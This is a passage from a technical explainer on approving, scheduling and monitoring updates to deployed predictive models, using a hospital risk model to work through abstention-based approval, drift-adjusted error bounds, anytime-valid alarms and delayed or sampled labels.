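where $\pi(s)$ is a prior probability that depends on $\eta_1$, $L_s$ is the sequence's loss in each past week, and $M_s$ is the bound of the option it would use now. The share of version B is the total weight of all sequences that would use B this week. With one new version per period there are about $10^{66}$ possible sequences over 50 periods, so nobody could list them. Feng proves that the short weekly update gives the same shares, because the prior probability of each change depends only on the option in use just before it.

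### Weighting several rules at once

The hospital doesn't know in advance which settings suit its patients and its developer. L2A therefore runs $m$ rules side by side, always including the one that only abstains. The rules start with equal weights. After each period, L2A multiplies each rule's weight by $e^{-\lambda L}$, where $L$ is the rule's average loss and $\lambda$ is the learning rate of this second layer. L2A then deploys the weighted average of the rules' shares.

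Suppose the hospital gives L2A three rules: always abstaining, repeated t-tests and the mixture from the example. In the week above, always abstaining has a loss of 10%. The t-test rule runs only B and has a loss of 6.0%, while the mixture has a loss of 6.8%. L2A starts by weighting the three rules equally. It therefore abstains on 35% of patients at first, because one rule always abstains, the t-test rule never does and the mixture abstains on 5% of patients.

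With $\lambda=1.6$, the average value in Feng's simulations, one such week lowers the always-abstain rule's weight only from 33% to 32%. If the losses were the same every week, that weight would fall to about 3% after 50 weeks, and the t-test rule would have nearly two-thirds of the total. A higher $\lambda$ would shift the weights faster but also change the guarantee on average risk. Feng used the highest $\lambda$ for which the theorem still gave the required guarantee.

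### The bound on average deployed risk

The theorem bounds the average deployed risk over $T$ periods, counting each abstention as a loss of $\delta$. The bound starts from $\delta$ and increases with the number of rules, the sampling noise, the possible drift and the chance that confidence bounds fail.

Let $r=\delta+\tilde\epsilon+V$, where $V$ is the most that a version's current risk can exceed its window risk. If the confidence bounds hold, no version that receives cases has a current risk above $r$. Let $\alpha_1$ be the probability, in any period, that at least one version's window risk is above its bound, and $\alpha_2$ the probability that one is above its bound by more than some amount $z$. With $g(x)=(1-e^{-\lambda x})/x$, the theorem can be written as

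$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\lambda\delta+\frac{\ln m}{T}+\frac{\lambda^2}{8n}}{(1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\,g(r)+\alpha_1\,g(r+z)+\alpha_2\,g(1)},$$

where $R_t$ is the risk of whatever L2A deploys in period $t$ and $n$ is the number of labelled cases per period.

The proof tracks the total weight of all the rules, without rescaling. The always-abstain rule starts with weight $1/m$ and incurs a loss of $\delta$ every period, so after $T$ periods its weight is $e^{-\lambda\delta T}/m$, and the total is at least that. High losses shrink the total. If L2A's risk in a period is $R$ and no rule's risk is above $r$, the total is multiplied by at most $e^{-g(r)R}$, apart from sampling noise. L2A's risk therefore can't stay high for too long, because the total would fall below the always-abstain rule's weight.

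One step in the published proof is too optimistic because it multiplies the probability that a bound fails by the average risk, as if the two were unrelated. A failed bound may allow a version with unusually high risk to run. Assuming instead that failures coincide with the highest risks adds only about 0.1 points for the hospital if its bounds fail 5% of the time.

The next table gives the hospital's guarantee under each of four rules, assuming its confidence bounds never fail. Each figure uses the best $\lambda$ for that case.

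| Length of use | $V$ = 1.25 points (%) | $V$ = 10 points (%) | No limit on drift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.8 | 13.8 | 19.2 |
| 2 years | 12.0 | 12.6 | 16.1 |
| 5 years | 11.2 | 11.6 | 13.7 |

The hospital would need about two years to get a guarantee near its 12% limit, and that guarantee covers only the average. Losses are higher in the early periods because L2A has not yet learned which rule works. As $T$ grows, this extra loss becomes negligible in the average, and the guarantee approaches the abstention cost of 10%.

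Raising $V$ from 1.25 to 10 points adds only 0.6 points to the two-year guarantee, because L2A moves weight to abstention when versions do badly. The highest risk in any single week, if the bounds hold, rises much more, from 11.65% to 20.4%.

Without a limit on drift, the formula is almost the standard one for this kind of weighting. Feng compares the two for ten rules, 50 periods, unlimited data and an abstention cost of 0.15. The standard theorem's best guarantee is an average risk of at most 0.30, with $\lambda=0.70$. If $V$ is 0.30, Feng's theorem gives the same guarantee with a learning rate nearly three times as high, so L2A can approve good versions much faster.

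### What abstention adds

MarkovHedge and similar algorithms guarantee a result close to that of the best sequence of versions in hindsight. If every version has a risk of 20%, this guarantee allows a risk of about 20%. L2A's guarantee also includes a comparison with a rule that always abstains, so it is close to 10% at the hospital, however bad the versions are. L2A can therefore safely include blind approval among its rules, and the weight of blind approval shrinks if it does badly.

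A locked model could not replace abstention, because its risk can drift and the abstention cost has to stay fixed. At the hospital, keeping that cost fixed depends on having enough doctors. Under L2A, they would assess 70 of the 200 patients in the first week of the example. If the extra work raised their error rate to 15%, the abstention cost would also be 15%, and a guarantee calculated from 10% would be too low.

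A system that abstains on every patient also satisfies the guarantee, so we can learn little from the theorem about how useful L2A is. Its usefulness depends on how quickly it identifies good versions, which Feng studied in experiments.

### Simulations with four kinds of drift

Feng simulated 50 periods with 75 labelled cases each and repeated this 15 times. The developer refitted a logistic regression model every period. The abstention cost was equal to the first model's risk. There were four scenarios:

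- **Targeted shifts:** the population changes whenever the t-test rule approves a new version, so that the version then does worse than abstaining.
- **Small, frequent shifts:** the population changes slightly every four periods, and the developer alternates between training on one and up to five periods of data.
- **Stable population, improving versions:** the developer trains each version on all the data so far.
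- **Stable population, unreliable versions:** the developer usually trains on only the last two periods, so most new versions are worse, but uses all the data every fourth period.

No fixed rule did well in all four scenarios. Repeated t-tests worked well in the stable populations and badly under targeted shifts, while MarkovHedge did the reverse. L2A with 12 rules matched or beat the best fixed rule in every scenario, but L2A with only four rules did not always do so.

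The advantage was clearest under small, frequent shifts, where L2A with 12 rules had a significantly lower average risk than any fixed rule. No mixture of the four familiar rules suited this scenario, but the larger set contained a better option, which used the settings from the hospital example. L2A also abstained more over time under targeted shifts and less in the stable populations.

The simulated populations all satisfied Feng's drift condition with the same $V$ and $W$ that the method used. The results therefore support the method when its drift assumption is correct, but they don't show what happens when $V$ is too small.

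### Intensive care records and Yelp reviews

Feng also tested L2A on two real datasets. The first was MIMIC-IV, a public collection of intensive care records from the Boston hospital mentioned earlier. The simulated developer used a random forest to predict deaths in hospital and retrained it every quarter on the past two years of data. The abstention cost was 0.10, which was the locked model's risk by the end.

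Blind approval had the lowest average risk, at 0.075. Repeated t-tests and both versions of L2A averaged about 0.08, while MarkovHedge did poorly because it abstained too often. L2A gradually moved its weight towards blind approval. Its loss was about 0.005 higher than blind approval's because it also guards against drift that makes frequent updates harmful, which never happened in these records.

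In the second dataset, the developer trained a new neural network each month to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. Abstaining counted as an error of one star, and by the end the locked model did worse than that. Repeated t-tests did best, and L2A did almost as well. MarkovHedge again approved good versions too slowly.

A different simple rule performed best on each dataset, which is a good reason to learn the rule from data. But both datasets drifted slowly enough for regular retraining to work. Neither contained a sudden deterioration that would make abstention useful, so the evidence that L2A handles such deterioration comes from the simulations and the theorem.

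### How far the guarantee reaches

In the simulations, Feng set the permitted average risk at 1.6 times the abstention cost. With the hospital's abstention cost of 10%, the permitted risk would be 16%, well above the hospital's limit. The hospital could set it at 12% instead, but would then need a lower learning rate or a longer period of use. It could also lower the abstention cost, for example by sending cases to more experienced doctors.

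The guarantee concerns the expected average over many possible runs, so the average in a single run may be higher. It also depends on the assumed $V$ and $W$, which past data cannot confirm. If the estimate of $V$ is too low, the guarantee will be too optimistic, and the hospital may also choose too high a learning rate as a result.

Feng assumes correct labels for a representative sample in every period. This assumption rules out models that predict the effect of a treatment, since staff see what happened to a patient with the treatment or without it, never both. L2A also controls only one measure of loss. If a new version raised fewer false alarms but missed more patients who needed intensive care, its error rate could fall while patients were worse off. The hospital could assign a higher loss to missed patients, but L2A would still not control the risk separately for each group of patients.

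### When to deploy an update

L2A reconsiders its choice every period. A hospital may prefer to schedule updates in advance, because each one requires testing and staff training. Frequent updates bring improvements sooner, but successive versions then differ less, so a new version is more likely to be worse by chance.

Suppose that each extra week of training data lowers a version's risk by 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A version trained one week after the incumbent is then worse than the incumbent 31% of the time, and one trained four weeks after is worse 16% of the time. Weekly updates would cause about 16 harmful changes a year, compared with two for updates every four weeks.

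In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) look for the update schedule with the best average performance that keeps the expected number of harmful updates below a chosen limit. They retrain on many historical or simulated data sequences to estimate how well each version will perform and how likely each possible replacement is to do harm. They treat a schedule as a path through the training dates. Each step on the path adds the expected performance of the version in use to the schedule's total performance, and adds the next replacement's probability of harm to the expected number of harmful updates. They then find the best schedule by dynamic programming, which builds the best long path from the best shorter ones.

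In their analysis, a much stricter budget requires only moderately longer waits between updates. In the hospital example, evenly spaced updates would have to be about 6 weeks apart to keep the expected number of harmful updates in a year below 1. For a budget of 0.1, the interval is about 15 weeks, and for 0.01 it is about 27 weeks. The best schedule may be uneven, with more frequent updates while versions are improving quickly and reliably.

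In one simulation with clear improvements, the method achieved 82% of the gain from updating every period, with an expected 0.01 harmful updates. The best regular schedule achieved 53%. The method also did at least as well as the simpler schedules on data from a large stroke trial. This is partly to be expected, because it used the same estimates of gain and harm as those schedules and searched over a set that included them. With few historical sequences, errors in the estimates could put the true number of harmful updates above the budget.

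*The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) examines how long an organisation should wait before judging a model that uses new measurements missing from its old records. For example, a hospital that introduces a new blood test has results only for patients admitted since then. A candidate model trained on those patients may start out worse than the incumbent and improve as data accumulate. At each review, the organisation can switch to the candidate, abandon it, or keep collecting data.

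If the gap between the candidate's current and eventual performance shrinks in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power $-\alpha$, the best time to evaluate it grows as $T^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, where $T$ is the length of time over which the organisation can benefit. With $\alpha=0.5$, the best waiting time is four times as long when $T$ is eight times as long. If the candidate learns faster, the best time to decide is earlier. The costs of data, training and switching mainly determine whether the switch is worthwhile at all.

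In a credit-scoring study, Digalakis and colleagues found that a rule that extrapolated recent improvement came close to the best possible result. Rules based only on current performance sometimes dropped good candidates too early because the results were noisy. A single evaluation at a fixed date worked only when the date happened to be about right.

Both analyses assume that the incumbent's performance stays constant, whereas L2A allows it to drift. When the incumbent deteriorates faster than newly trained versions, these formulas understate the harm from waiting, and the hospital should probably update sooner.

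### Recalibrating or retraining

A hospital can update a model by recalibrating it instead of retraining it. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities but leaves the ranking of patients essentially unchanged. If patients with a predicted risk of 20% now need intensive care 30% of the time, recalibration changes 20% to 30%. It can't fix a model that no longer distinguishes high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A recalibrated model is still a new version, and its error rate can change if the hospital keeps the same alarm threshold.

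Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested a rule that decides each year whether to recalibrate or retrain a model, based on how much the inputs have changed. If the change is small, the rule does nothing. After a moderate change, it recalibrates the model if calibration has become poor. After a large change, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if calibration or ranking has become poor.

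The rule was applied to a model that predicted which borrowers would default, using a dataset of 1.35 million loans, and was evaluated on loans from 2010 to 2018. The cost of retraining was set at five times that of recalibration.

| Policy | Ranking (AUC) | Average calibration error (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 | 45 |
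| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 3.2 | 12 |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a borrower who defaults as riskier than one who does not. Yearly retraining was best on both measures. The triggered rule achieved about 60% of yearly retraining's gain in AUC with one retraining and two recalibrations. At the stated prices, those three actions cost 7, not 12. The difference may be the cost of the initial training, which was not counted for the policy without updates.

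Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that performance changed least from year to year under the triggered rule. Its lead over yearly retraining was small, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Stability is also a doubtful goal on its own, since a model can perform equally badly every year. Rahman and Tabassum chose the rule's thresholds using the same nine years on which they evaluated it, which probably makes the rule look better than it is. The study is best read as an illustration that occasional retraining can provide much of the benefit of yearly retraining.

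### Approved change plans for medical AI

When Feng proposed L2A, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was considering a system in which manufacturers would describe future changes in advance. Manufacturers can now do this in a predetermined change control plan, which lets them make the listed changes without submitting a new application for each one. The FDA first published its guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025, according to Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*.

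The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. An approval rule such as L2A would belong among the validation methods. The agency reviews the plan together with the device's application. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance explains which changes still require a new application.

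The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use has been in draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to complete it in the 2027 fiscal year and to draft advice on generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that covers monitoring after release, and it is accepting comments until 19 October. The paper sets no policy, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

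## Can the bound be checked continuously?

Once a version is running, the hospital will want to check its error rate every week and act as soon as something seems wrong. An ordinary 95% bound is valid for only one planned check, so weekly checks need different bounds or a different kind of guarantee.

### Fifty-two looks a year

Over 52 weekly checks, the expected number of 95% bounds that are too low can reach 52 × 0.05 = 2.6, whether or not the bounds are independent. If each bound uses only its own week's cases, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 93%. With a four-week window, bounds that are too low tend to come in runs, because an unusually good week stays in the window for four checks.

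The failures do the most harm when the hospital acts on the first good result. Suppose a version's risk is constant at just above 12%, and the hospital permanently clears it the first time its bound falls below 12%. The version has at most a 5% chance of passing any one check, but over a year of separate weekly checks it could well pass at least once.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) simulated 36 monthly checks of a loan model. Each monthly 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, but all 36 did so in only 14% to 18% of the simulated runs. Dividing the 5% error rate by 36 raised that figure to about 95% but made the intervals at least 1.5 times as wide.

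The hospital could likewise divide its 5% by 52. With 64 errors in 800 cases, the exact binomial bound on window risk would rise from 9.8% to 11.4%. Adding the drift allowance of 1.25 points would put the bound on current risk above the 12% limit.

### Bounds that hold at every check

An anytime-valid bound holds with its stated probability however often the hospital checks it. This guarantee relies on Ville's inequality, which implies that the gambler introduced earlier has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one euro into 20 at fair odds. If the chance were higher, the gambler could make a profit on average by stopping at 20 euros, which is impossible at fair odds.

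To turn it into a formula, suppose that before each case the gambler spends everything on tickets that pay $\theta$ euros if the model errs and 1 euro if it does not. For a case with risk $r_i$, the fair price of a ticket is $1+r_i(\theta-1)$. After $t$ cases with $E_t$ errors, the gambler's wealth is

$$\frac{\theta^{E_t}}{\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+r_i(\theta-1)\big)}.$$

The hospital doesn't know the individual risks. But for a given running risk $\bar r_t$ (the average risk since monitoring began), the product is largest when all the risks are equal. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the wealth never reaches $1/\alpha$, so at every $t$

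$$\theta^{E_t}<\frac1\alpha\big(1+\bar r_t(\theta-1)\big)^t.$$

Solving for $\bar r_t$ gives the bound

$$B_t=\frac{(\alpha\,\theta^{E_t})^{1/t}-1}{\theta-1}.$$

If $\theta$ is below 1, the gambler profits from correct predictions and $B_t$ is an upper bound on the running risk. If $\theta$ is above 1, the gambler profits from errors and $B_t$ is a lower bound. The hospital must choose $\theta$ before it sees any outcomes. The risk may drift or depend on earlier outcomes, as when doctors react to last week's errors.

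The table gives 95% upper bounds for an observed error rate of 8%, with $\theta=0.75$ in the last column.

| Weeks | Cases | Exact binomial, one planned look (%) | Anytime-valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 11.9 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 800 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| 13 | 2,600 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| 52 | 10,400 | 8.5 | 9.2 |

At 800 cases, allowing looks at any time loosens the bound by 0.8 points. With a single $\theta$, the bound stops improving at about 9.1%. A bound by Howard and colleagues avoids this by averaging over gamblers with many different stakes. It has no simple formula, but free software computes it. Podkopaev and Ramdas use it because it remains valid for the running risk under drift. They also tried adjusting an ordinary bound for repeated looks by giving each successive look a smaller share of the error probability. In their stable-population simulation, a betting bound was tighter than this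 adjusted bound at every sample size they tested.

These bounds apply to the running risk and don't yet include an allowance for drift. Drift of half a point a week could put the current risk about 13 points above the running risk after a year, so a long record alone gives the hospital little assurance about the present week.

### An alarm for a version in use

The procedure of Podkopaev and Ramdas compares a version's running risk with its risk before release. It has three steps.

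1. Before release, compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on the version's risk from held-out cases.
2. In use, update an anytime-valid lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk as outcomes arrive.
3. Raise an alarm when $L_t>U+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the increase in risk that the hospital will tolerate.

Suppose the version made 80 errors on 1,000 test patients. If the hospital splits its 5% equally between the two bounds, the 97.5% exact binomial upper bound is $U=9.9\%$. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds 11.9%.

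If the running risk never exceeds the original risk by more than the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only if $U$ was below the original risk or $L_t$ was above the running risk at some time. By the union bound, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on a network trained to read clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the distortions they tested, only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it looked the mildest to a person. The test raised no alarm on clean images. A different kind of test, which checks for any change in the data, behaved much the same whether or not a slow drift reduced accuracy.

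The hospital can also use a fixed alarm level, such as 10%. It then needs no bound from before release, so the whole 5% can go to the lower bound.

### Alarms use lower bounds, permissions use upper ones

A lower bound above the limit is evidence that the risk is too high, and an upper bound below the limit is evidence that it is acceptable. The chance of error is at most 5% in each case, where the error is a false alarm when using the lower bound and clearing a version that should not run when using the upper bound.

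With moderate amounts of data, the hospital often has neither kind of evidence. If a version makes 88 errors in 800 cases, its observed error rate is 11%, and the 95% lower and 95% upper bounds on its window risk are 9.2% and 13.0%. A limit of 12% lies between these bounds, so the hospital has no grounds to raise an alarm or to permit the version to keep running. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't show that a version is safe, especially soon after release, when the lower bound is still far below the observed rate.

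The two decisions can follow different timetables. If the hospital scheduled four formal permissions a year, each would get an error probability of 1.25%. With 64 errors in 800 cases, the bound on current risk would be 11.7%, just within the limit, and the guarantee would cover all four permissions together. The hospital could check for alarms weekly between these dates.

### What a running average hides

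Suppose a version's risk is 8% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 16%. After $k$ more weeks, its running risk is

$$\frac{50\times8+16k}{50+k}\ \text{per cent}.$$

This passes 10% only in week 17 after the jump. The four-week moving average is exactly 10% after one week and 12% after two, so it passes 10% in the second week.

An alarm on the running risk comes even later, because the lower bound, not just the average, has to exceed 10%. With $\theta=1.1$ and errors at their expected numbers, the alarm takes 25 weeks, by which time the model has made 400 more errors than it would have made at 8%. The long good record causes the delay, since the same alarm would have come after three weeks if the risk had been 16% from the first week of monitoring.

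### A test for a changing sequence of versions

In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extend the test to models that adjust themselves to each new batch of inputs. Each adjustment makes a new version, so they count each batch as a period and monitor the average deployed risk. They compare it with the risk of the original model and otherwise keep Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule.

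They ran the test on three image collections with four common adaptation methods, repeating most experiments 20 times. They bounded the original model's risk using 1,000 labelled images, set the tolerance at five percentage points, and allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm. Their sampling allowance for the original risk, as printed, is 6.1 points, but Hoeffding's formula requires only 4.3. With the printed allowance, an alarm requires the lower bound to be 11 points above the original model's measured error rate.

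When labels were available, the test raised alarms for photographs with heavy added noise and for school portraits from 1970 to 2013, which were classified by a model trained on portraits from 1930 to 1969. It raised none for unaltered photographs, or for satellite images on which errors increased but stayed within the tolerance. On the noisy photographs, a variant that works without labels needed fewer than 25 batches of 32 images to raise an alarm. The test with labels can't be slower, as long as the variant's assumption holds.

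When the noise grew gradually, the error rate still exceeded the tolerance, but later with adaptation than without it. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that detection may be too slow for settings where delays have serious consequences.

Averaging over versions also delays the alarm when a replacement is bad. If the hospital runs good versions at 8% for 50 weeks and then a bad one at 16%, the alarm takes the same 25 weeks. To avoid this, the hospital could start a separate test for each version and give successive versions shrinking shares of the error probability, as it did for candidates.

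### The price of a sliding window

A sliding window drops the earlier good record, but each new week of data brings another chance of a false alarm. In a four-week window of 800 cases, 95 errors are enough to put the 95% lower bound above 10%. If the true risk stays at exactly 10%, the bound will exceed 10% by chance in nearly 5% of weeks, so a false alarm is certain eventually.

The hospital can keep the total chance at 5% by giving week $t$ a share proportional to $1/t^2$, but the number of errors in the window needed for an alarm then keeps growing, from 119 after one year to 128 after ten. A risk of 16% produces 128 errors on average, so a jump to that level after ten years might go unnoticed for some time.

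Most work on detecting changes accepts that false alarms will happen and requires a long average time between them. One method starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by Lorden that if each test has a false-alarm probability of $\delta$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ steps. With weekly steps, $\delta=5\%$ guarantees an average of only 20 weeks. Guaranteeing ten years requires a $\delta$ of about 1 in 520.

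Xu uses a version that needs only one running total. Let $e_t$ be the factor by which week $t$ multiplies the wealth of a gambler betting that the risk is above the alarm level. The total starts at $D_0=0$ and follows

$$D_t=(1+D_{t-1})\,e_t.$$

The 1 is the euro that a new gambler brings each week. If the risk is never above the alarm level, $D_t$ grows by at most 1 a week on average. If the alarm goes off when $D_t$ reaches 520, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 520 weeks, and the chance of a false alarm in the first year is at most 10%.

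For an alarm level of 10%, the hospital can use

$$e_t=\frac{\theta^{\text{errors in week }t}}{(1+0.10(\theta-1))^{200}}.$$

With $\theta=1.7$, a typical week of 16 errors cuts a gambler's wealth by more than 99%, and a week of 32 errors multiplies it by 31. After the error rate jumps to 16%, $D_t$ is about 32 in the first week and about 1,000 in the second, so the alarm comes in the second week.

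In Xu's simulations, a threshold of 20 guaranteed an average of at least 20 months between false alarms, but 49% to 58% of the 144-month runs had at least one false alarm. The simulated model was exactly at the edge of the acceptable range, where false alarms are most likely.

### Betting against the current risk

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the current risk has ever exceeded a limit $\epsilon$. With $z_i$ for the loss on case $i$, the gambler's wealth is

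$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\epsilon)\big),$$

and the alarm comes when it reaches $1/\delta$. The stake $\lambda_i$ can be anything from zero up to, but not including, $1/\epsilon$, as long as it depends only on earlier cases. If the current risk never exceeds $\epsilon$, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$. Cases need not be independent, because the test uses each case's risk given everything that came before.

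One week above the limit is enough to justify this alarm, even if the running risk is still low. The test may nevertheless react slowly, and Timans and colleagues show that the worst-case delay grows with the length of the good period before the change. In their experiments, the stake was approximately

$$\lambda=\frac{\hat\mu-\epsilon}{\hat\sigma^2+(\hat\mu-\epsilon)^2},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of past losses. The stake is zero when $\hat\mu$ is below the limit, and it also has a ceiling. If the hospital computes $\hat\mu$ from the whole record, the gambler doesn't start betting until week 17 after the jump, and the alarm again takes about 25 weeks. If it computes $\hat\mu$ from the last four weeks, the alarm comes in week three.

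Using a window to set the stakes preserves the guarantee, because the stakes still depend only on past data. Recomputing the wealth from only the cases in the window would break the guarantee, because the gambler would keep starting over. Timans and colleagues warn that short windows make false alarms more likely.

The next table compares the hospital's options when the error rate jumps to 16% after 50 weeks at 8%. The alarm level is 10%, and the number of errors always equals its expected value.

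| Test | Risk it concerns | Weeks to alarm | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average since monitoring began | Running | 25 | 5% chance of ever having one |
| Four-week window, error shared over all weeks | Window | 4 | 5% chance of ever having one |
| Betting, stakes from the last four weeks | Current | 3 | 5% chance of ever having one |
| New test every week | Current | 2 | At least ten years on average |

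The differences between the last three rows depend on the size of the jump and the chosen stakes. The new weekly tests have an advantage here because $\theta=1.7$ suits a jump to 16% particularly well.

Timans and colleagues tested their method on outlier detection with image classifiers, satellite images from successive years, and sensor readings from a ship's turbine as it wore out. They set both the limit and the permitted chance of a false alarm at 10%, and repeated each experiment 50 times. Their test had the shortest delays among the methods that controlled false alarms. Comparing the raw running error rate with the limit was faster but gave too many false alarms. The team monitored many decision thresholds at once, but the guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover a user who keeps switching to whichever threshold looks best.

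### Harder cases or a worse version?

A correct alarm shows that risk has risen, but not why. In the first example of drift, the hospital's risk rose by two points only because more of its patients were older. The cases had become harder on average, but the model version was no worse on either age group.

The hospital can look for this by comparing error rates within groups. Suppose that in four weeks the model makes 13 errors on 320 younger patients and 67 on 480 older ones. The overall rate is 10%. Reweighting the two groups to their original shares of 60% and 40% gives $0.6\times13/320+0.4\times67/480$, or 8.0%, so the change in age mix accounts for the whole increase. But patients may also have become sicker within each age group, and adjusting for age would not correct for that.

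Xu studied a similar problem in models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, more people refinance and early repayments rise. A lender needs to know whether to adjust the predicted level or to review the relationship between scores and repayment. In the study's model, a loan with score $s_i$ has odds of early repayment of $e^{a+bs_i}$, where $a$ is the level for that month and $b$ is the calibration slope. If $m$ loans repay early, the probability that they are one particular set $A$ of $m$ loans is proportional to

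$$\exp\Big(b\sum_{i\in A}s_i\Big).$$

The level cancels because it multiplies the probability of every set of $m$ loans by the same factor, $e^{ma}$. A test based on which loans repaid, given how many did, can therefore monitor the slope however the level changes. It does not monitor the current, window or running risk.

The data covered 1.3 million US mortgages from 1999 to 2025. For a model retrained every January, Xu kept each month's loans and number of early repayments fixed and randomly drew which loans were repaid early, assuming a constant slope. These draws reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in AUC from 2004 to 2015 and 70% from 2016 to 2025, though the 95% intervals were wide (57–100% and 48–100%). Much of the movement in AUC could therefore have occurred without any change in the relationship between scores and early repayment.

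These percentages don't measure the effect of case mix alone, because the draws also include sampling noise and the changing number of repayments. Xu had predicted that the AUC expected from each month's mix of scores would explain at least 70% of the variance in actual AUC, but it explained between 7% and 45% across six model histories.

Simulations isolated the effect of case mix by changing the spread of scores but not their relationship to outcomes. A standard cumulative-sum chart raised an alarm in 74% of these runs and a chart of AUC in 17%, while a slope test that restarted every month raised none. But when performance really did deteriorate, with the slope falling from 1 to 0.55, the slope test took a median of 45 months to detect it, compared with 16 for the cumulative-sum chart.

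In the mortgage records from 2016 on, a test of the level raised an alarm in January 2018 for both the retrained model and one frozen in 2015. The main slope test, which checked whether the slope had fallen below a set minimum, raised no alarm for either. Taken alone, these results would suggest adjusting the predicted level and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. However, a test for any change in slope detected a fall for the frozen model in April 2018. Xu also chose the main slope test after seeing the results, which weakens its lack of alarms as evidence.

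The cause of an alarm affects what the hospital should do next. If the model's error rate on older patients has always been 14%, retraining it on more recent records of the same kind may not help, but sending more of those patients to a doctor might. If the error rate on older patients has risen, a new version is more likely to help. In either case, a current risk above 12% breaks the hospital's limit, because the limit applies to the patients the hospital treats now.

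## What if labels are late, scarce or affected by the model?

The calculations so far assume that each week the hospital learns the correct outcomes of 200 representative cases in time for the next week's decision. Many systems don't have such data. Customers report fraud weeks after a payment, expert reviews cost money, and a doctor who acts on a prediction may change the outcome that would have tested it.

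### Late labels

Suppose an expert has to confirm each outcome and the review takes $d$ weeks. Every case in the window is then $d$ weeks older than before. With a weekly drift limit $D$ and a window of $w$ weeks, the drift allowance becomes

$$D\Big(\frac{w+1}{2}+d\Big).$$

A one-week label delay raises the hospital's bound on current risk from 11.0% to 11.5%. A two-week delay raises it to the 12% limit, and a four-week delay raises it to 13.0%.

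The added term $Dd$ does not depend on the length of the window, so the best window is still four weeks. More labels would lower the bound, but with a four-week delay, even a one-week window requires a drift allowance of 2.5 points. If the observed error rate is 8%, no number of labels can bring the bound below 10.5%.

### Outcomes that arrive at different speeds

A delay that differs between good and bad outcomes also biases the error rate. Suppose a version's risk is $R$, and staff so far know the outcomes of a share $a$ of its errors and a share $c$ of its correct predictions. Among the known outcomes, the error rate is about

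$$\frac{aR}{aR+c(1-R)}.$$

A model that makes 16 errors and 184 correct predictions in a week has an error rate of 8%. If staff learn of a missed patient as soon as intensive care admits them, but confirm uneventful stays only at discharge, they might know of 12 errors and 46 correct predictions by the end of the week. The error rate would then appear to be 21%. If staff learned of errors more slowly than correct predictions, they might know of 4 errors and 138 correct predictions, and the rate would appear to be 3%. Card fraud is like the second case, because a fraudulent payment looks legitimate until the customer disputes it.

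The simplest remedy is to wait. If all outcomes are known within two weeks, the hospital can leave out cases more recent than that and add one point to the drift allowance. It could also correct the early counts. If 75% of errors are usually found in the first week, it can estimate a total of 16 from 12 known errors. But that percentage comes from earlier weeks and may also drift.

Some outcomes never arrive, for example because a patient moves to another hospital. Counting all of them as errors keeps the upper bound valid but makes it looser. With 64 known errors and 16 missing outcomes among 800 cases, the exact binomial bound on window risk rises from 9.8% to 11.9%, and the bound on current risk is 13.2%. Missing outcomes for only 2% of patients are therefore enough to push the bound on current risk above the hospital's limit.

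### Scarce labels and random sampling

If staff could check only 50 cases a week, a four-week window would contain 200 cases. If 16 of those were errors, the bound on current risk would be 13.1%. A window of six or seven weeks would lower it to about 12.8%. Fifty labels a week without delay therefore give a slightly lower bound than 200 labels a week that arrive four weeks late.

These bounds require staff to choose the cases at random from everyone in the window. If staff check only the cases the model is unsure about, they will find more errors per case but overestimate the risk. Suppose the hospital admits 1,000 patients in a week and the model is unsure about 100 of them. It errs on 35% of the unsure cases and 5% of the others, so its risk is $0.1\times35\%+0.9\times5\%=8\%$. Staff who check only the unsure cases will find an error rate of 35%.

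Checking some of both kinds allows a correction. If staff check all 100 unsure cases and a random 100 of the other 900, they should find 35 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. The raw error rate is 20%. Each checked case from the second group stands for nine patients, so the corrected rate is $(35+9\times5)/1000=8\%$. In general, staff divide each loss by the probability $\pi_i$ with which they selected the case:

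$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}\frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i},$$

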